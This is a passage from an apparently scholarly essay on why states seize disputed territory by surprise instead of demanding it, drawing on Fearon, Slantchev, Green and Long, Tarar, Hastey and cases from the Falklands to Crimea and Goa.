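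Britain demanded that Argentina withdraw and sent a fleet. American mediators repeatedly told the Argentine leaders that Britain was preparing to fight, that the United States would take Britain's side and that Argentina would lose, but they did not change their minds. They had more troops on the islands than Britain could land, and once the fighting began they overestimated the damage they were doing. Even after defeat was obvious, they ordered resistance to continue until the local commander persuaded them that he had to surrender, which he did on 14 June. About 900 people had died, slightly fewer than the 1,000 deaths usually required to classify a conflict as a war, but Altman counts it as one.

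So Argentina was wrong about both whether Britain would fight and who would win. Ngo attributes Britain's different responses to the seizures of Southern Thule and the Falklands to visibility. He argues that British policymakers did not value either place much, but the second seizure was a public humiliation. That is surely part of the answer, but the Falklands also had about 1,800 residents, nearly all of them British by descent and loyalty, while Southern Thule had none. Onishi cites Altman's finding that seizures are more likely to lead to war when the land has inhabitants or a garrison, and the Falklands had both.

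### How defenders respond

In roughly a third of territorial faits accomplis, the defender does not immediately try to recover the land. Case studies from the South China Sea to the Falklands suggest that defenders hold back only when the land is not vital and restraint offers some benefit, such as a better chance of a wider settlement or greater freedom to deal with a more pressing threat.

Crimea doesn't fit this account well. It had a major naval base, and the whole world could see Russia taking it, so Ukraine had strong reasons to respond. Ngo writes that Ukraine responded immediately to recover it. But Ukraine's response was diplomatic and legal, and in March 2014 it ordered its remaining forces in Crimea to withdraw. The second condition fits better, since Ukraine faced a possible invasion of the mainland and had few troops ready to meet one. This suggests that a defender may give up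 something vital if fighting for it would put even more at risk.

Most defenders who try to reverse a seizure succeed. If a third of defenders don't try and most of the others succeed, between a third and two-thirds of seizures survive. This is almost exactly the range that Altman's totals allow for initial land grabs.

Onishi found ten cases between 1946 and 2001 in which the defender threatened force to restore the previous situation, and the threat worked in only one of them.

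| Case | What the challenger did | What happened after the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Buraimi, 1952 | Saudi Arabia occupied an oasis claimed by Oman and Abu Dhabi | Britain retook it by force in 1955 |
| Suez, 1956 | Egypt nationalised the canal | Britain and France attacked, but Egypt kept it |
| Cuba, 1962 | The Soviet Union installed missiles | The Soviet Union removed them |
| Rann of Kutch, 1965 | Pakistan occupied Kanjarkot, in a marsh disputed with India | They fought, and arbitrators gave Kanjarkot to Pakistan |
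| Straits of Tiran, 1967 | Egypt closed the straits to Israel | Israel reopened them by war |
| Sinai, 1969 | Israel kept land it had occupied in 1967 | Egypt fought for over a year without regaining it |
| Bekaa Valley, 1981 | Syria moved anti-aircraft missiles into Lebanon | Israel destroyed them in 1982 |
| Falklands, 1982 | Argentina occupied the islands | Britain retook them |
| Kuwait, 1990 | Iraq conquered the country | A US-led coalition drove Iraq out |
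| Badme, 1998 | Eritrea occupied a border town | Ethiopia retook it in 1999 |

In six of the nine failures, the defender or an ally acting for it later restored the old situation by force. Seven of the ten gains, including Cuba, were eventually undone. Gains are therefore often reversed, though rarely by threats.

Onishi started from Sechser's list of threats, so the ten cases exclude defenders who accepted the loss in silence or counter-attacked without making a demand. The study also leaves out demands to stop a move still under way, and captured ships and hostages, since the captor seldom means to keep them. But it includes changes made with large-scale force, such as the conquests of Kuwait and Sinai, and changes other than taking territory, such as the blockade of the Straits of Tiran.

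Only Buraimi, Kanjarkot, the Falklands and Badme are plainly land grabs. The threat failed in all four, and in three the defender's side then retook the land by force. Four cases are very few, but they are consistent with Altman's finding, which Onishi also cites, that threats almost never undo a land grab.

President Kennedy used both threats and concessions to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. He blockaded the island and gave Moscow a day to agree to remove the missiles, but he also promised not to invade Cuba and to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

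One case in ten is also well below the rate in Sechser's data, where targets complied fully with a third of compellent threats after 1945. The sample of seizures is too small for the exact gap to mean much, but Onishi offers a good reason to expect one. A state that thinks its adversary will fight and win probably won't attempt a seizure. The states that do are mostly those that have already decided the adversary won't fight, or that they can cope if it does. Threats made after a seizure are therefore aimed mostly at the governments least likely to believe them.

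In all nine failures among the case histories, the state that had made the gain doubted the other side's will to fight, its own risk of defeat, or both. In at least five, it had formed that view before it acted. Nasser expected Britain to attack Egypt straight after he nationalised the Suez Canal or not at all. When an Anglo-French ultimatum arrived three months later, he took it for a bluff, and the attack astonished him. Saddam Hussein thought the United States would give up if Iraq could keep its losses to four soldiers for every American. Eritrea's president said that withdrawing from Badme was as unthinkable as the sun failing to rise.

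Some of this confidence was justified. Pakistan had the stronger force around Kanjarkot, and Israel's air force could hold off the Egyptians in Sinai. But all nine states that ignored a threat then had to fight. A challenger should therefore take an explicit demand to withdraw much more seriously than these nine governments did. These cases do not show that defenders usually fight, since those with no intention of fighting had little reason to issue a threat.

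Success also makes it harder to back down. Nasser could not have given back the canal after the celebrations in Egypt, and Galtieri put himself in the same position. Onishi treats this pressure as only a contributing cause, because it was strong in just those two cases and neither government believed the threat anyway.

A challenger's estimate of its adversary therefore tends to stay fixed until the fighting tests it. Challengers that expected an easy conquest often give up once they see that the defender is more determined, and outside support weaker, than they thought. But by then the defender has had to start the war that the challenger was betting it would avoid.

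## Why a threat must reveal a capability and a seizure need not

Any state can say that it will fight, even one that does not intend to or would lose if it did, so sensible governments discount threats. A challenger that wants to gain land by threat must overcome this scepticism before it gets anything, while one that seizes the land can leave the matter until afterwards.

This difference may be one reason seizures outnumber successful threats. A threat works only if the defender believes the challenger can carry it out, so the defender will want evidence, such as troops massed at the border or a successful test of a new weapon. But that evidence also helps the defender prepare, and if the defender refuses the demand, the challenger has to attack an enemy that knows what is coming. A seizure avoids this problem because the challenger acts before the defender can adjust.

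How much the challenger loses by giving evidence of a capability depends on what it has to show. It loses very little by showing an army that foreign attachés have watched on parade for years, but a secret method of switching off the defender's radar might lose all its value once revealed.

### Why defenders do not take a rival's word

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight. Both sides lose something by fighting, so both would do better to agree in advance on the outcome the war would have produced. Part of his answer is that a government has private information, which its rival lacks, about its own army and willingness to fight. In his illustration, two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each is certain that it would win, each expects to gain $80 from a war, and no division of $100 can give both that much.

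The two governments could in principle share what they know, find out which of them was wrong and settle. But each has reasons to mislead the other. To get better terms, a state may exaggerate its strength or resolve. It may also hide its strength if revealing it would leave the state vulnerable or spoil a first strike. Its rival knows this and gives little weight to what it says.

Fearon uses a model of a fait accompli to demonstrate the problem. State A chooses any change to the status quo, and state B either accepts the change or goes to war. Suppose that B can first announce what it would fight for, at no loss to itself. Whatever B intends, its best announcement is the one that leads A to take the least, so A learns nothing from it. An announcement is informative only if it brings a loss that a bluffer would not accept. Fearon lists five common ways for a state to take on such losses: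 building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops in a foreign country, and creating domestic political penalties for backing down.

In this model the defender makes the announcements, but the same reasoning applies to a challenger making a demand. Some of the five methods reveal little that is militarily useful. A president who promises on television to recover a lost province shows resolve by staking his career on it. He tells the defender which province to reinforce, but not how he would take it. It is harder for a challenger to show capability without helping the defender.

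Japan faced this difficulty before its war with Russia in 1904. It spent much of 1903 trying to get Russia to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Tsar's government refused, largely because it believed Japan was too weak to dare attack, and most European observers also expected Russia to win any war. Japan's leaders had better information. Their intelligence service had given them a clear picture of Russian forces in the region, and they knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their own army. Their chief of staff put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately.

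Fearon argues that Japan could not use this knowledge in the negotiations. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made it less likely to win. Japan wanted a compromise and would probably have got better terms if Russia had known the truth.

### Hiding strength in a crisis

Fearon acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out the theory of how such concealment leads to war. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010) offered one such theory, starting from China's entry into the Korean War.

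In the autumn of 1950, American-led United Nations forces were advancing into North Korea, and China wanted to stop them before they unified Korea. It issued warnings through its press and through a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted. Meanwhile, it moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea by mountain roads. The men hid by day, and officers could shoot anyone who moved when aircraft appeared. In late November, American commanders still believed that their side's more than 440,000 troops faced no more than about 70,000 Chinese. On 24 November, General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive that he expected to end the war by Christmas, and the Chinese counterattack defeated it.

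Schelling found China's secret entry into the Korean War hard to explain. He thought that if China had entered openly and early, the UN command might well have stopped where it was. China instead chose "stunning tactical advantages but no prospect of deterrence". Slantchev argues that China could not have both. If it had shown its troops, American aircraft might have destroyed the columns on the roads, and Washington might have sent a larger force. China was trying to protect the status quo, but a challenger demanding land has the same problem.

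In Slantchev's model, one state makes a demand of another that does not know whether the first is strong or weak. The second state accepts or refuses, and if it refuses, it decides whether to mobilise further before the war begins. Extra mobilisation is worthwhile only against a strong opponent, so a defender that receives a large demand can infer that it faces a strong state and should mobilise. Under some conditions, a strong state does best by sometimes making the same modest demand as a weak state. It gives up part of what it could have won by bargaining, but it faces an unprepared enemy if bargaining fails.

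Slantchev finds that states hide their strength less often as surprise becomes more valuable. The defender knows how badly an unprepared fight against a strong enemy would go, so it mobilises on weaker suspicion, and the challenger gains less by pretending to be weak. A challenger with a devastating secret weapon therefore can't rely on silence to keep the defender unprepared if the defender has any reason to suspect that such a weapon exists. Concealment is more attractive when the defender finds mobilisation expensive.

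In Slantchev's model, the strong state can hide its strength, but it still has to make a demand. It cannot simply seize something, an option Tarar later modelled. Slantchev's result explains why a challenger might not want to show what it can do, but leaves open whether it would then turn to a seizure.

### Capabilities that disclosure can destroy

A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) contrasts such weapons with clandestine capabilities, which may not work at all once the adversary knows about them. These usually exploit a weakness that the adversary has not noticed and could repair. For example, the United States has reportedly tried to make North Korean missiles fail by cyber and electronic means. North Korean engineers could fix the flaws involved if they found them.

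The title refers to Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks. The machine fails to prevent an attack because the Soviets have not yet told anyone about it. They could have announced it without making it less effective, but a state with a clandestine capability may not be able to do the same. If it says nothing, it deters nobody. If it claims to have the capability but offers no proof, the adversary will probably not believe it. A demonstration would prove the claim, but the adversary could then start work on a countermeasure.

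Demonstrating a capability is especially awkward for a challenger that is demanding land. The defender can ask for time to consider the demand, use that time to fix the weakness the demonstration revealed, and then refuse.

There is a little evidence that this consideration affects behaviour. *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes research in which wargame players treated cyber capabilities differently from conventional and nuclear ones. The preliminary results suggest that players may be less likely to make a threat that could give an adversary information about a cyber capability. This fits the first half of the argument, that having to reveal a capability discourages threats. It doesn't show that the players seized things instead, and people in a game may be more or less careful with secrets than governments.

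### When a state can afford to reveal

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states in a long peacetime rivalry sometimes do better to reveal clandestine military capabilities, which scholars have mostly assumed states keep hidden. They expect a state to reveal a capability when it could replace that capability if lost and doubts that the rival can produce an effective countermeasure. Long explained the reasoning in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, a 2021 *International Security* podcast episode. A state with several ways of doing something can lose one and still do it. A rival may be able to fix faulty software by changing a few lines of code, but may need years to fix a physical weakness.

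According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command systems. It had no obvious substitute, and the Soviets could probably have closed the gaps it exploited fairly easily, so Washington had good reason to keep it secret. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet air-defence communications after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. Green and Long note that these intercepts were useful but hardly unique, and that the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their procedures.

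Green and Long's longest case concerns American efforts to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the US Navy could find these submarines, which gave Washington a warning of Soviet preparations for war that it could get in few other ways. American officials thought the Soviets could easily fix the problem if they learned of it, so they kept the capability secret. John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, revealed the secret. The Soviets then built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines closer to home, where their own forces could protect them, and the Americans took years to recover part of the capability. By the 1980s the US Navy was confident that the Soviets would struggle to build very quiet submarines however much they knew, and its leaders began to discuss the subject openly in testimony to Congress. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets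 that the problem was too hard to overcome.

This is good evidence for the theory, because the same country hid a capability when it thought the rival could counter it and advertised a similar one when it thought the rival could not. But the United States was trying to discourage the Soviet Union from competing, not demanding that it hand something over by a deadline. Long thinks disclosure is usually much less useful in a crisis, because the adversary may back down, repair the weaknesses it has just learned about, and reopen the dispute two years later. The exception is when the state can make its gain hard to reverse.

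Territory is easier to keep than most concessions, because the defender would have to attack to get it back. A challenger may therefore be quite willing to give up a secret to gain territory if its threat would succeed, but it should worry about the threat failing. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, are also less sceptical than Long about disclosure in a crisis. They argue that states might choose it as a substitute for direct military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

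A state may also be able to prove what it can do without showing how. This is the main correction Holmes (2020) makes in *Article Review 145*, his review of Green and Long's article. A navy could, for example, convince its rivals that it can hit ships accurately from hundreds of miles away while keeping the technical details of its missiles and sensors secret. Green and Long had suggested something similar in their earlier essay. They write that in the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets know that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth.

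That example is encouraging for would-be coercers but not conclusive. Stealth aircraft are hard to counter even for a country that understands them, so the Soviets might have failed even if they had known more. Partial disclosure seems least likely to work for a software flaw, because an adversary whose radar goes blank knows where to start looking.

Disclosing a capability may also spread the technology, a risk that Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) raised in *Correspondence*, part of an exchange about Green and Long's article. A rival that learns of a capability might copy it as well as counter it. A challenger that expects to need its lead again should therefore be more reluctant to reveal the capability than one with a single demand to make.

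### An example with numbers

Suppose a challenger wants an island that it values at 10. The challenger has a method of attack that works well by surprise but much less well if the defender expects it.

| | Chance of success | Cost | Average value to the challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise seizure | 0.8 | 2 | 6 |
| Attack after a refused threat | 0.4 | 3 | 1 |

Each value is the prize times the chance of success, minus the cost, so the surprise seizure is worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6.

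If the challenger instead issues a threat and shows what it can do, the defender hands over the island with some probability *p*, and the challenger gets the full 10. If the defender refuses, the challenger attacks a prepared enemy, which is worth 1. On average the threat is worth 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 9*p*. This is more than 6 only if *p* is greater than 5/9, so the challenger should threaten only if it thinks the defender is at least slightly more likely to give in than to refuse.

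If disclosure did not reduce the attack's value, the challenger could still make an attack worth 6 after a refusal. The threat would then be worth 10*p* + 6(1 − *p*), or 6 + 4*p*, which is never less than 6, so the challenger would lose nothing by threatening first. In this example, seizing without warning is better only because disclosure reduces the attack's value from 6 to 1.

The threat is at least believable, because attacking the prepared defender is still slightly better for the challenger than doing nothing. If preparation cut the chance of success below 0.3, attacking would be worse than doing nothing. A defender that realized this would refuse, and the challenger would have ruined its threat by proving that it had the means to carry it out. A state faces this problem when its secret weapon depends on a flaw that the defender can quickly repair.

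The example treats *p* as fixed, but a challenger can influence it. Showing more evidence should raise *p* but make an attack after a refusal less valuable. Giving up surprise may itself convince the defender that the challenger doesn't need it. This follows the logic of *Signaling Strength with Handicaps* (Reich 2022), which argues that a strong state can signal its strength by deliberately making itself less effective in combat, because strong states fight better under a handicap than weak states do.

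The 0.8 may also be too high for a capability the challenger has kept completely secret. Holmes warns that forces that have never practised with a weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly, and that the weapon may not work at all. If this lowered the chance of a successful seizure to 0.5, the seizure would be worth only 3.

### Three kinds of secrecy

A challenger might hide three things that are easily confused: what it can do, when and where it will act, and what it has done.

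A capability is hidden when the defender does not know the challenger has it. Surprise requires much less secrecy, since a defender who knows the challenger's forces well may still not know when they will move. A threat always gives up some surprise, because the defender has to learn what the challenger wants. A threat exposes a hidden capability only if the defender would not otherwise believe that the challenger could win.

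The best-known land grabs depended on surprise rather than hidden capabilities. Britain knew that Argentina had marines, India knew that Pakistan had infantry, and Ukraine knew that Russia had troops in Crimea, where it leased a naval base. Seizure was attractive in these cases partly because a demand would have given the defender time to reinforce. Green and Long's work on clandestine capabilities therefore probably explains few of the seizures in Altman's count. The risk of losing surprise by making a demand explains more of them, but it does not explain the seizure of Goa, where Portugal had years of warning.

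A state whose military strength is already well known can make a threat without giving up much. Hitler had little need to reveal anything new about German forces in September 1938. He gave up surprise by threatening Czechoslovakia, but that mattered less once France had abandoned the country.

Concealment after the act serves a different purpose, because the defender can no longer prepare. Naumov and Orejola (2023), in *Shhh! The Logic of Clandestine Operations*, point out that the US Department of Defense distinguishes between covert and clandestine operations. Broadly, a covert operation hides who is responsible, and a clandestine one hides the operation itself. Their example of a clandestine operation is the American U-2 flight that photographed Cuba on 14 October 1962. A land grab may be covert for a while, as in Crimea, but it can't stay clandestine, because the challenger intends to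 remain on the land.

Hiding responsibility can make it easier for the other side to avoid retaliating. Austin Carson's book on covert conflict, the subject of ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, examines this kind of secrecy. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew combat missions against American aircraft. Washington knew and kept quiet, which spared it public pressure to retaliate against the Soviet Union. The British government similarly kept quiet about Southern Thule. In both cases, the government that might have retaliated knew what had happened, but its voters did not.

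### A victim who cannot see the gun

A robber who grabs a wallet relies on his victim seeing his gun. If he hides it in his coat, he may still get the wallet, but the gun won't deter the victim from chasing him.

A challenger that hides its strength runs the same risk. In Fearon's fait accompli model, the defender accepts a loss as long as the challenger's total share is no more than *p* + *c*. *p* is the challenger's chance of winning a war (not the chance that a threat succeeds, as in the example above), and *c* is what the war would cost the defender, measured as a share of everything in dispute. A defender that underestimates *p* will fight over a seizure it would have accepted if it had known *p*. So a challenger with hidden strength has to take less than its real strength would allow, or accept a greater risk of war.

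Mahnken similarly argues in *Selective Disclosure* that rivals who know little about the United States' classified weapons may become too confident of winning, perhaps confident enough to use force. Opponents underestimated Japan in 1904 and China in 1950 in this way. Russia refused to compromise with Japan because it thought it could win, and MacArthur marched towards a Chinese army he didn't know was there.

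Suppose, in the numerical example, that the defender has a 0.3 chance of fighting back after a surprise seizure, and that the challenger would lose 10 in that case. This lowers the value of the seizure from 6 to 3. The threat, at 1 + 9*p*, is now better whenever *p* is greater than 2/9. At Sechser's overall compliance rate of about 41 per cent, the challenger should seize the island in the original version and threaten in this one. The payoffs are invented, so the example can't show which strategy is better for real states, but it does show that a moderate risk of retaliation can reverse the choice.

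The calculation somewhat favors threats because it assumes that the cost of fighting a prepared defender includes any further retaliation. If attacking after a refused threat brought the same extra loss of 3, the attack would be worth −2 and the threat would be a bluff. A bluff that worked with probability *p* would be worth 10*p*, so it would be worth more than the seizure only if *p* were above 0.3. A defender that understood the challenger's position would have little reason to give in.

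A challenger can try to avoid the problem by taking the island first and revealing its strength afterwards. Because it already holds the island, it only needs to deter a counterattack, which is generally easier than compelling a surrender. The seizure itself may also demonstrate the challenger's strength. Fearon notes that states sometimes go to war because they have no other credible way to show how strong they are, and a seizure that succeeds against the odds can do this on a smaller scale.

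But the defender can prepare after a seizure just as it can after a threat. If the landing succeeded because the challenger had disabled the defender's radar through a software flaw, the defender will look for the flaw, and the garrison may soon have to hold the island without that advantage. The challenger has at least gained an island by revealing its secret, whereas a refused threat would have revealed the secret and gained nothing. A seizure therefore suits a capability that the challenger needs only once much better than one it needs every day to keep what it has taken.

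Many challengers avoid the difficulty because they also have visible strength. Ukraine could see the Russian army across its eastern border when it was deciding whether to fight for Crimea. A challenger whose only advantage is secret may be able to take the island easily, but it will then have to show the defender a reason not to try to retake it.

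## Other explanations for why threats seldom win territory

Land grabs outnumber coerced cessions by about nine to one, even though a successful threat gains the same territory with less effort. A seizure requires troops to move in and stay, even if nobody shoots back, so it would make sense for a challenger to threaten first and seize the territory only if the defender refuses. The value of surprise explains only part of why land grabs are so much more common.

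Surprise is one of four explanations Altman offers, all of which treat each state as a single rational actor. The other three are that signals of resolve are too weak to convince defenders, that a challenger that threatens when it could have seized the territory looks irresolute, and that a defender loses little by refusing and waiting to see whether the threat is a bluff. Altman says there is not yet enough evidence to choose among the four.

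### Reasons to doubt a threat

If threats fail because they are weak signals, they should succeed more often when the challenger has done more to make them believable. Slantchev writes that threats generally have little effect without some show of force, and Sechser's figures on mobilisation are consistent with this. The West Irian case also fits, since Indonesia had visibly prepared to invade before the Dutch agreed to leave.

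But about 41 per cent of the threats in Sechser's data succeeded, so signals can't be hopelessly weak in general. Weak signals alone don't explain why land is hard to win by threat, or why cessions almost stopped after 1945. Another possible reason is the reluctance to start wars that Altman found in his later work on conquest. If states rarely start large wars any more, a threat to start one over a strip of border is harder to believe.

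Altman credits the next explanation to a suggestion by Fearon. Suppose a challenger could land on an island tomorrow but asks for it in a note instead. The defender may suspect that the challenger is unwilling to risk war, because a willing state would have gone ahead and landed. Resolute challengers therefore have a reason to skip the note, so irresolute ones send most of them, and defenders are right to be sceptical.

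If threats fail because making one instead of seizing the land looks timid, they should fail where the challenger could easily have seized the land and work where it could not. Germany's successful threat over the Sudetenland fits, since Czechoslovakia's fortifications ruled out a quick seizure. Memel does not fit, because Germany could easily have taken the port from Lithuania but demanded it instead, and Lithuania complied.

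The remaining explanation, which fits Memel better, concerns what a defender risks by refusing. Suppose a piece of land is worth 10 to the defender. If the challenger threatens only to take that land, a defender that refuses loses 10 at worst, and nothing if the threat is a bluff, so it should refuse whenever there is any chance of a bluff. If refusal would also bring 10 in other damage, the defender should refuse only if it thinks a bluff more likely than not. With 90 in other damage, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure. Threats should therefore work when the challenger can credibly threaten something much worse than the loss of the land. Lithuania had to consider the risk to the rest of the country, whereas Portugal lost little besides Goa by refusing to negotiate over it.

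These explanations are hard to separate because each depends on what a defender privately believed. Altman's count also includes very few cessions to test them on, and nobody has a list of the demands that governments considered and then dropped.

### Goliath's curse

Finland's experience in 1939 fits poorly with the idea that defenders refuse demands because refusing does them little harm. The Soviet Union demanded several islands, a strip of border near Leningrad and the lease of a naval base, and offered Finland about twice as much land elsewhere in return. Finland refused, fought a much larger army through the winter, and in March 1940 ceded more than Stalin had first demanded.

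*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) uses this crisis to explain why threats against much weaker states so often fail. A government that gives in may gain a reputation for doing so and invite further demands, so it weighs that risk as well as the loss of the land. A challenger that recognises the problem can ask for less or offer something in exchange, and then even a target worried about its reputation will accept. Sechser argues that strong challengers are more likely to underestimate how much compensation the target needs. The Soviet offer was generous in square miles, but the Finns would have lost defensible ground next to a neighbour that could easily come back for more.

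*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro 2021) also discusses the fear of a second demand. It argues that successful coercion needs both a credible threat of punishment if the target refuses and a credible assurance of restraint if it complies. Power strengthens the threat but weakens the assurance, so a powerful state also needs a reputation for restraint. The paper supports this argument with a survey experiment in which Americans responded to a hypothetical dispute with China. This is a reasonable test of how people think about assurances, but members of the public do not have to decide whether to give up territory.

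UVA Batten's *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse* extends the comparison to Ukraine in 2022, where Russian threats again failed before an invasion that went badly.

A challenger that seizes land avoids some of this difficulty, because the defender does not have to believe any assurance before the land changes hands. The assurance still matters afterwards, because a defender that expects the challenger to return may fight over a loss it would otherwise have tolerated. Goliath's curse applies only to strong challengers, so it does little to explain why Argentina chose to seize islands from a country with a stronger navy and nuclear weapons.

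### Tarar's model of the choice

A seizure presents the same puzzle as a war. It is costly, so the two states should be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than the seizure would. Leventoglu and Tarar (2008) noted that in nearly all standard models, either one state accepts the other's first offer or they go to war. In *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016), Ahmer Tarar added a third possibility, the fait accompli.

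In Tarar's model, a satisfied state and a dissatisfied state dispute something divisible, such as territory. The dissatisfied state can open negotiations or seize part of the territory at some cost to itself. If it seizes territory, the satisfied state either accepts the loss or goes to war. Hastey, who builds on the model, notes that Tarar keeps the balance of power fixed.

A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose the whole territory is worth 1, the challenger has a 0.5 chance of winning a war for all of it, and the defender would lose 0.2 from the fighting itself. The defender expects 0.3 from a war, so it will tolerate any seizure that leaves it at least that much, and the challenger can raise its share to 0.7. If carrying out the seizure reduces the challenger's gain by 0.05, it ends up with 0.65. The defender could offer 0.65 in advance and keep 0.35,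 which leaves it better off and the challenger no worse off. A seizure is therefore unnecessary when both sides know all the numbers.

Now suppose the defender does not know how costly a seizure would be for the challenger. If the cost is 0.05, the challenger will accept no less than 0.65; if it is 0.25, the challenger will accept 0.45. Offering 0.65 prevents a seizure in either case and leaves the defender with 0.35. Offering 0.45 leaves the defender with 0.55 if the cost is high, but if the cost is low, the challenger rejects the offer and raises its share to 0.7, leaving the defender with 0.3. The defender should therefore make the lower offer unless it is more than 80 per cent sure that the cost is low. Seizures then happen when the defender reasonably risks the lower offer and the challenger's cost turns out to be low. As in Fearon's model, the challenger could not solve this problem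 merely by announcing that its costs are low.

In Tarar's other case, which does not depend on uncertainty, striking first brings a military advantage, for instance because the land in question is high ground. Suppose the challenger would win a war with probability 0.6 if it moved first and 0.4 if the defender did, and that seizing land reduces its payoff by 0.1. By moving first, the challenger can take up to 0.8, for a net gain of 0.7. To prevent the seizure, the defender would have to settle for 0.3. But the defender can get 0.4 by attacking first, since it would win with probability 0.6 and lose 0.2 from fighting. It therefore has no reason to honour a settlement that gives it 0.3, and because the challenger knows this, it has no reason to wait for one.

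In this version of the example, bargaining fails whenever the gain from moving first exceeds the cost of a seizure. This condition is easier to meet than it would be if the challenger's only alternative to bargaining were war, because the gain would then have to exceed the combined cost of war to both states.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because both states would like a settlement but neither can commit to keeping one. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that the same mechanism links attacks driven by a first-strike advantage with preventive wars, which a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. In both, a large and rapid shift in power can wreck a deal. A challenger that stops to negotiate causes such a shift by losing its chance to move first. Before Tarar's article came out, Jackson wrote in War on the Rocks that the fait accompli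 in Tarar's account was the consequence of a commitment problem.

The Siachen Glacier in Kashmir fits this case well. In April 1984 India flew troops to the passes above the glacier because it believed Pakistan was about to occupy them. Whoever arrived first would be very hard to dislodge, so an Indian demand that Pakistan stay away would mainly have given Pakistan a reason to hurry.

### Rising states

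Hastey's model, like Tarar's, allows a state to seize territory, but it lets the balance of power change. A rising state and a declining state each hold part of a disputed territory, and the rising state's chance of winning a war grows by the same amount each turn until the shift in power ends. Each turn, the declining state can attack or offer a new division of the territory. The rising state can accept the offer, attack, or seize some land at a lower cost than war. If it seizes land, the declining state can accept the loss or fight.

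Hastey builds on an earlier model by Powell in which the rising state could only accept an offer or go to war, so the declining state could exploit its rival's fear of war. Suppose the rising state will eventually have a 0.6 chance of winning, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.2. War would then be worth 0.4 to the rising state, so a share of 0.4 is enough to keep it from fighting. If it can also seize land, and doing so reduces its payoff by only 0.05, it can exploit the declining state's fear of war instead. It could seize enough to raise its share to 0.8, so the declining state has to offer 0.75 to prevent the seizure.

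The declining state may therefore decide to fight early. If the rising state's chance of winning is only 0.3 at the start, an immediate war is worth 0.5 to the declining state. That is less than the 0.6 it could expect to keep if its rival could not seize territory, but twice the 0.25 it will keep now that its rival can. It may still wait if it can enjoy its larger share for long enough first. Hastey concludes that when the rising state can seize territory, war is possible under more conditions than Powell found, and the declining state is worse off even if peace holds.

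*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2016) presents a model in which both players become more hawkish when conflict would be more harmful to them, because an opponent that dreads a fight is more likely to concede. The challenger commits itself to fight unless the other side gives way, which is closer to a threat than a seizure. A defender's fear of war can therefore encourage either threats or seizures, so it can't explain on its own why states prefer one.

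When both sides in Hastey's model know everything, the declining state either concedes just enough or fights at once, and the rising state never seizes anything. This is nearly the reverse of Altman's record, in which seizures are common and concessions under explicit threat are rare. Seizures in the model, as in Tarar's first case, come from uncertainty about how much a seizure would cost the challenger.

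The declining state can learn how much a land grab would hurt the rising state by offering little and watching the response. Each turn without a land grab suggests that it would hurt a lot, and the first one shows that it hurts less than the declining state had hoped. The declining state can then make better offers, or attack if it now expects to lose too much. The rising state can exploit this. Even if seizing land would hurt it badly, it may do so early, at a loss, so that its rival mistakes it for a tougher opponent and concedes more. A rising state that has very little to lose from a land grab may hold back until it is too strong for a preventive war to be attractive. The declining state revises its estimate most when the shift in power ends, since the rising state no longer gains by waiting.

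Hastey tests the model on China's maritime disputes. In the South China Sea, China's navy grew far faster than those of Vietnam and the Philippines, neither of which could patrol the disputed waters effectively. China went from harassing fishing boats to building and arming artificial islands. In the East China Sea, where Japan modernised its forces, patrolled regularly and obtained public American support, China probed but seized nothing. China also began its moves in the South China Sea well before it had caught up with the United States, which counts against the older idea that a rising state challenges the existing order only when it approaches parity.

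Two cases can't separate the effect of growing power from that of easy seizures, because both conditions were present in one sea and largely absent in the other. Hastey also allows that China's restraint towards Japan might be genuine or might hide a greater willingness to act later, so the model fits either reading. Taylor Fravel, whose research Hastey cites, found that China had used force in earlier territorial disputes only when it thought its position was weakening.

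The model also leaves out the most important comparison here, between seizing land and demanding it, because the rising state cannot make a demand in the model. Hastey explains well why a rising state might seize land instead of waiting or going to war, but leaves it to Tarar and Altman to explain why it would not send an ultimatum first.

### Leaders, oppositions and officers

One explanation, which doesn't treat the state as a single rational actor, is that leaders find it less humiliating to have land taken than to agree to give it up. A leader who loses an island to a surprise landing can denounce the seizure and promise to get the island back, while one who yields under threat has to sign the island away.

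António Salazar, Portugal's dictator, behaved in this way over Goa. He ordered a badly outnumbered garrison to fight to the death, and later expelled the governor from the armed forces for surrendering. Portugal recognised Indian sovereignty only in 1974, after a revolution overthrew the dictatorship. The terms for West Irian suggest the problem can be eased. The Dutch handed the territory to the United Nations rather than directly to Indonesia, and the agreement promised its people a later vote on their future, so the Dutch government could say it had given up a colony without surrendering it to Sukarno.

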